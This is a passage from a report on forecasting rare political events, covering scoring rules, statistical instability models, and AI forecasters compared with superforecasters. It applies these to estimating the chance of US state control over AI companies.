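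The same forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists put it at 5 percent and the others at 13, so the specialists scored better when no war came. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single war would have reversed the ranking. For catastrophes they recommend the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a war breaks out, forecasts of 1 and 10 percent get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic score therefore discourages forecasters from rounding a small risk down to zero.

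### Statistical models of political instability

Statistical models avoid some of the problems of human judgment. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) covers outbreaks of instability around the world from 1955 to 2003. Using only a few variables, its model distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80 percent accuracy. Unlike most studies of judgment, this one directly tested forecasts of rare breaks from stability.

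A model with 80 percent accuracy can still be wrong in most of its alarms when the event is rare. Suppose that instability begins in 20 of 1,000 cases, and that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the unstable cases and 80 percent of the stable ones. It then detects 16 of the 20 outbreaks but also raises 196 false alarms among the 980 stable cases, so only 16 of its 212 alarms, or 7.5 percent, are right. An alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated risk from 2 percent to 7.5 percent, but a forecaster who read it as an 80 percent chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

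PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004* summarizes a later re-examination that found the model had performed well from 1995 to 2004 and significantly worse afterward. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings deteriorated in a similar way, apparently because the causes of instability had changed. A model of industry takeovers based on railroads, steel mills and oil fields could likewise be inaccurate for AI if the causes of takeovers are different.

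### Are forecasts below 10 percent too high or too low?

The reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* admired racetrack odds, but horses with very long odds win even less often than those odds imply. As a result, people who bet on them lose more than people who bet on favorites. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias. The bias may arise because some bettors enjoy the chance of a big win and others overestimate small probabilities.

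In prediction markets, the long wait for a payout also helps keep contracts on unlikely events overpriced. If traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and the exchange paid no interest, a contract paying $1 if an event with a 2 percent chance happened within three years could cost up to about 13 cents before anyone had a reason to bet against it.

Forecasters who don't bet money may instead underestimate the chance of rare events. Participants in the Good Judgment Project were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, especially in their most confident forecasts, although training and teamwork reduced this to 1 point. When forecasts near zero are overconfident, the events happen more often than predicted, as the border changes did. It would therefore be a mistake to lower a panel's estimate of 4 percent just because markets tend to overprice long shots.

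To tell whether events priced at 5 percent really happen 3 percent of the time, a researcher would need roughly 300 independent cases for the difference to be twice the expected random error. Contracts on rare political decisions are too few and too closely related to provide that many independent cases.

### AI forecasters against skilled people

AI systems have improved quickly on ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close around November 2026.

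By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

One main objection is that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result. The other is that entrants could see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of 527 human and AI forecasters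 had clearly beaten the price they were given. An AI system that stayed close to Kalshi's 40 percent for a takeover would repeat any errors that market's few traders had made.

Metaculus compares AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of an old baseline. These are the head-to-head scores for the team of leading bots, where zero means a tie:

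| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

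Some other comparisons are less reliable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2025, but *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting parity claims based on questions with known answers, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) contrasts a score of 0.0225 for human experts with 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 model, but the experts' figure is a median, and their mean was 0.1573. A median hides occasional large misses, which are what matter for rare events. A forecaster who gave every event a probability of zero would have a perfect median score as long as most of the events didn't happen.

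AI forecasters therefore deserve about as much trust as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that AI still trailed the best superforecasters. The weakness on conditional questions affects the response column of a trigger table more than the trigger column.

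People and AI systems have also underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise proves little, but Alexander describes years of such underestimates. Some experts dispute that anything is wrong with the forecasts. If the pattern continues, estimates of the chance of a rival's breakthrough or an AI-enabled attack are more likely to be too low than estimates of the chance of a war.

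### Checking forecasts against the rules of probability

Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of a rival's breakthrough at 25 percent, an AI-enabled attack at 40 percent, both together at 12 percent, and at least one of them at 45 percent. By the inclusion-exclusion rule, the last figure should be 25 + 40 − 12 = 53 percent, so at least one of the four estimates is wrong. Researchers can also check whether a forecast changes when the question is reworded, or whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100 percent.

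*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how serious an inconsistency is by the profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting it. Suppose a system gives state control 20 percent and "no state control" 70 percent, which implies 30 percent for state control. The trader's best correction is the geometric mean of the two odds, the same calculation as for pooling two forecasters:

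√(0.25 × 0.429) = 0.327, or a probability of 24.7 percent

The guaranteed profit is about 0.013 in units of the logarithmic score. If the system's two answers had implied 1 percent and 5 percent, the profit would be 0.016. The method therefore penalizes a 4-point inconsistency near zero slightly more than a 10-point one between 20 and 30 percent, which makes it suitable for rare events.

A forecast can pass the consistency checks and still be inaccurate. A system that gave every trigger and every combination of triggers zero probability would pass, and so would a table of wild guesses that used the right formulas. Tetlock and colleagues link consistency with accuracy because the nuclear specialists' forecasts were the most consistent across different periods. But they found no significant difference in consistency between specialists and others in their regression. Consistency checks are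 most useful for finding answers that should be reviewed.

### What AI can and can't add to a trigger table

An AI system could draw up dozens of lists of triggers in an afternoon, perhaps from the viewpoints of a Pentagon lawyer, a bank regulator and a Chinese official. This could reduce the kind of omissions seen in the fault tree experiments. But the lists would draw on much of the same published writing, so a trigger could appear on all of them and still be unlikely, or appear on none and still happen. Combining more answers doesn't guarantee a more accurate result either. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots almost tied with them.

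AI could also make conditional forecasts that are too numerous for a human panel. Five triggers have 32 combinations, and adding five background conditions, such as tension with China or a new president, makes 1,024. Alexander describes the hope that enough of these forecasts would isolate the effect of one trigger, by comparing cases that differ only in whether it happened. The forecasts could also replace the noisy-OR assumption that triggers work independently. The result would depend on including the right conditions, and producing all 1,024 forecasts would not show that they are accurate.

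The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to observe the true effect of the change. Good results would show that AI systems understand the difference between a sign of an event and a cause of it, but would not show how Congress or a president would respond to an attack.

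### Why one takeover question can't settle the matter

Suppose the illustrative table gives 15.7 percent for a takeover by the end of 2029, a market gives 40 percent, and an observer considers the two equally credible. The outcome would not be enough to establish which forecast is better. If no takeover happens, the observer's confidence in the lower figure should rise only to 0.843 / (0.843 + 0.60), or 58 percent. If one does happen, confidence in the higher figure should rise to 72 percent.

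More questions help slowly. At a true rate of 5 percent, the chance that twenty independent questions all resolve "no" is

0.95²⁰ = 36%

If a test covers twenty independent events that each have a 5 percent chance of happening, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of them will happen. A forecaster who said zero every time would then get a perfect score and beat one who correctly said 5 percent. The same result would be strong evidence against a method that had said 15.7 percent each time, since it would have given that result only a 3 percent chance. But there aren't twenty independent questions about a US takeover. Asking separately about twenty AI companies would not create them, because the same officials would decide every case.

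Researchers can instead score forecasts of events that happen sooner and more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants of the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so the result couldn't settle which group was right about the long-term risks on which they still disagreed.

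Suitable questions for testing someone who forecasts state control include whether Congress renews the Defense Production Act by December 11, whether the full appeals court rehears Anthropic's case, and whether the government delays another model by more than 30 days. A forecaster who does badly on these probably doesn't understand the politics well enough to estimate the chance of anything larger.

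Doing well on questions about restrictions is weaker evidence, because forecasters may disagree about whether restrictions would lead to state control. Suppose two forecasters agree that a serious AI-enabled attack has a 40 percent chance of bringing new restrictions. One thinks 25 percent of such restrictions would grow into lasting control, and the other thinks 2.5 percent would. They therefore put the chance that the attack leads to lasting control at 10 percent and 1 percent, but they would earn identical scores on every question about restrictions.

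### Which method suits which estimate

Trigger probabilities have the best support. Wars, corporate failures and cyberattacks happen often enough to have base rates, and both superforecasters and AI systems have done well on similar questions over periods of up to a year. To estimate the chance of a trigger by 2029, a forecaster can compound a yearly rate and reconsider that rate each year. Estimates for AI breakthroughs need a wider range that extends further upward, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

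The record is much thinner for response probabilities. Historical cases, including the shocks that led to no takeover, give a starting point, and specialists in law and defense can explain how AI companies differ from railroads or banks. Specialists can sometimes foresee a rare government decision, as they did in the nuclear forecasts, but the border forecasts show that expertise alone isn't enough. Conditional forecasts from people or AI systems can supplement the history once the forecaster has removed the background chance of a takeover. A range such as 5 to 20 percent is easier to defend here than a single number.

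Because the paths can depend on one another, the estimate should use an explicit model of how one event leads to another and which causes they share, and should be checked for contradictions. No study described here scored forecasts of how several rare political events would combine. In the illustrative table, this missing evidence matters less for the total than for revising the estimate after a trigger has occurred.

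The residual path can't have a track record, because nobody can score a cause before someone has named it. Forecasters can at least detect when the allowance for unlisted causes is too small by making direct estimates before they see a list, and by comparing separate lists from people and AI systems. They could also record, each time the government extends its control over AI, whether the cause was on their list. If half of the causes weren't, it would be hard to defend giving the residual path less than a fifth of the total probability.
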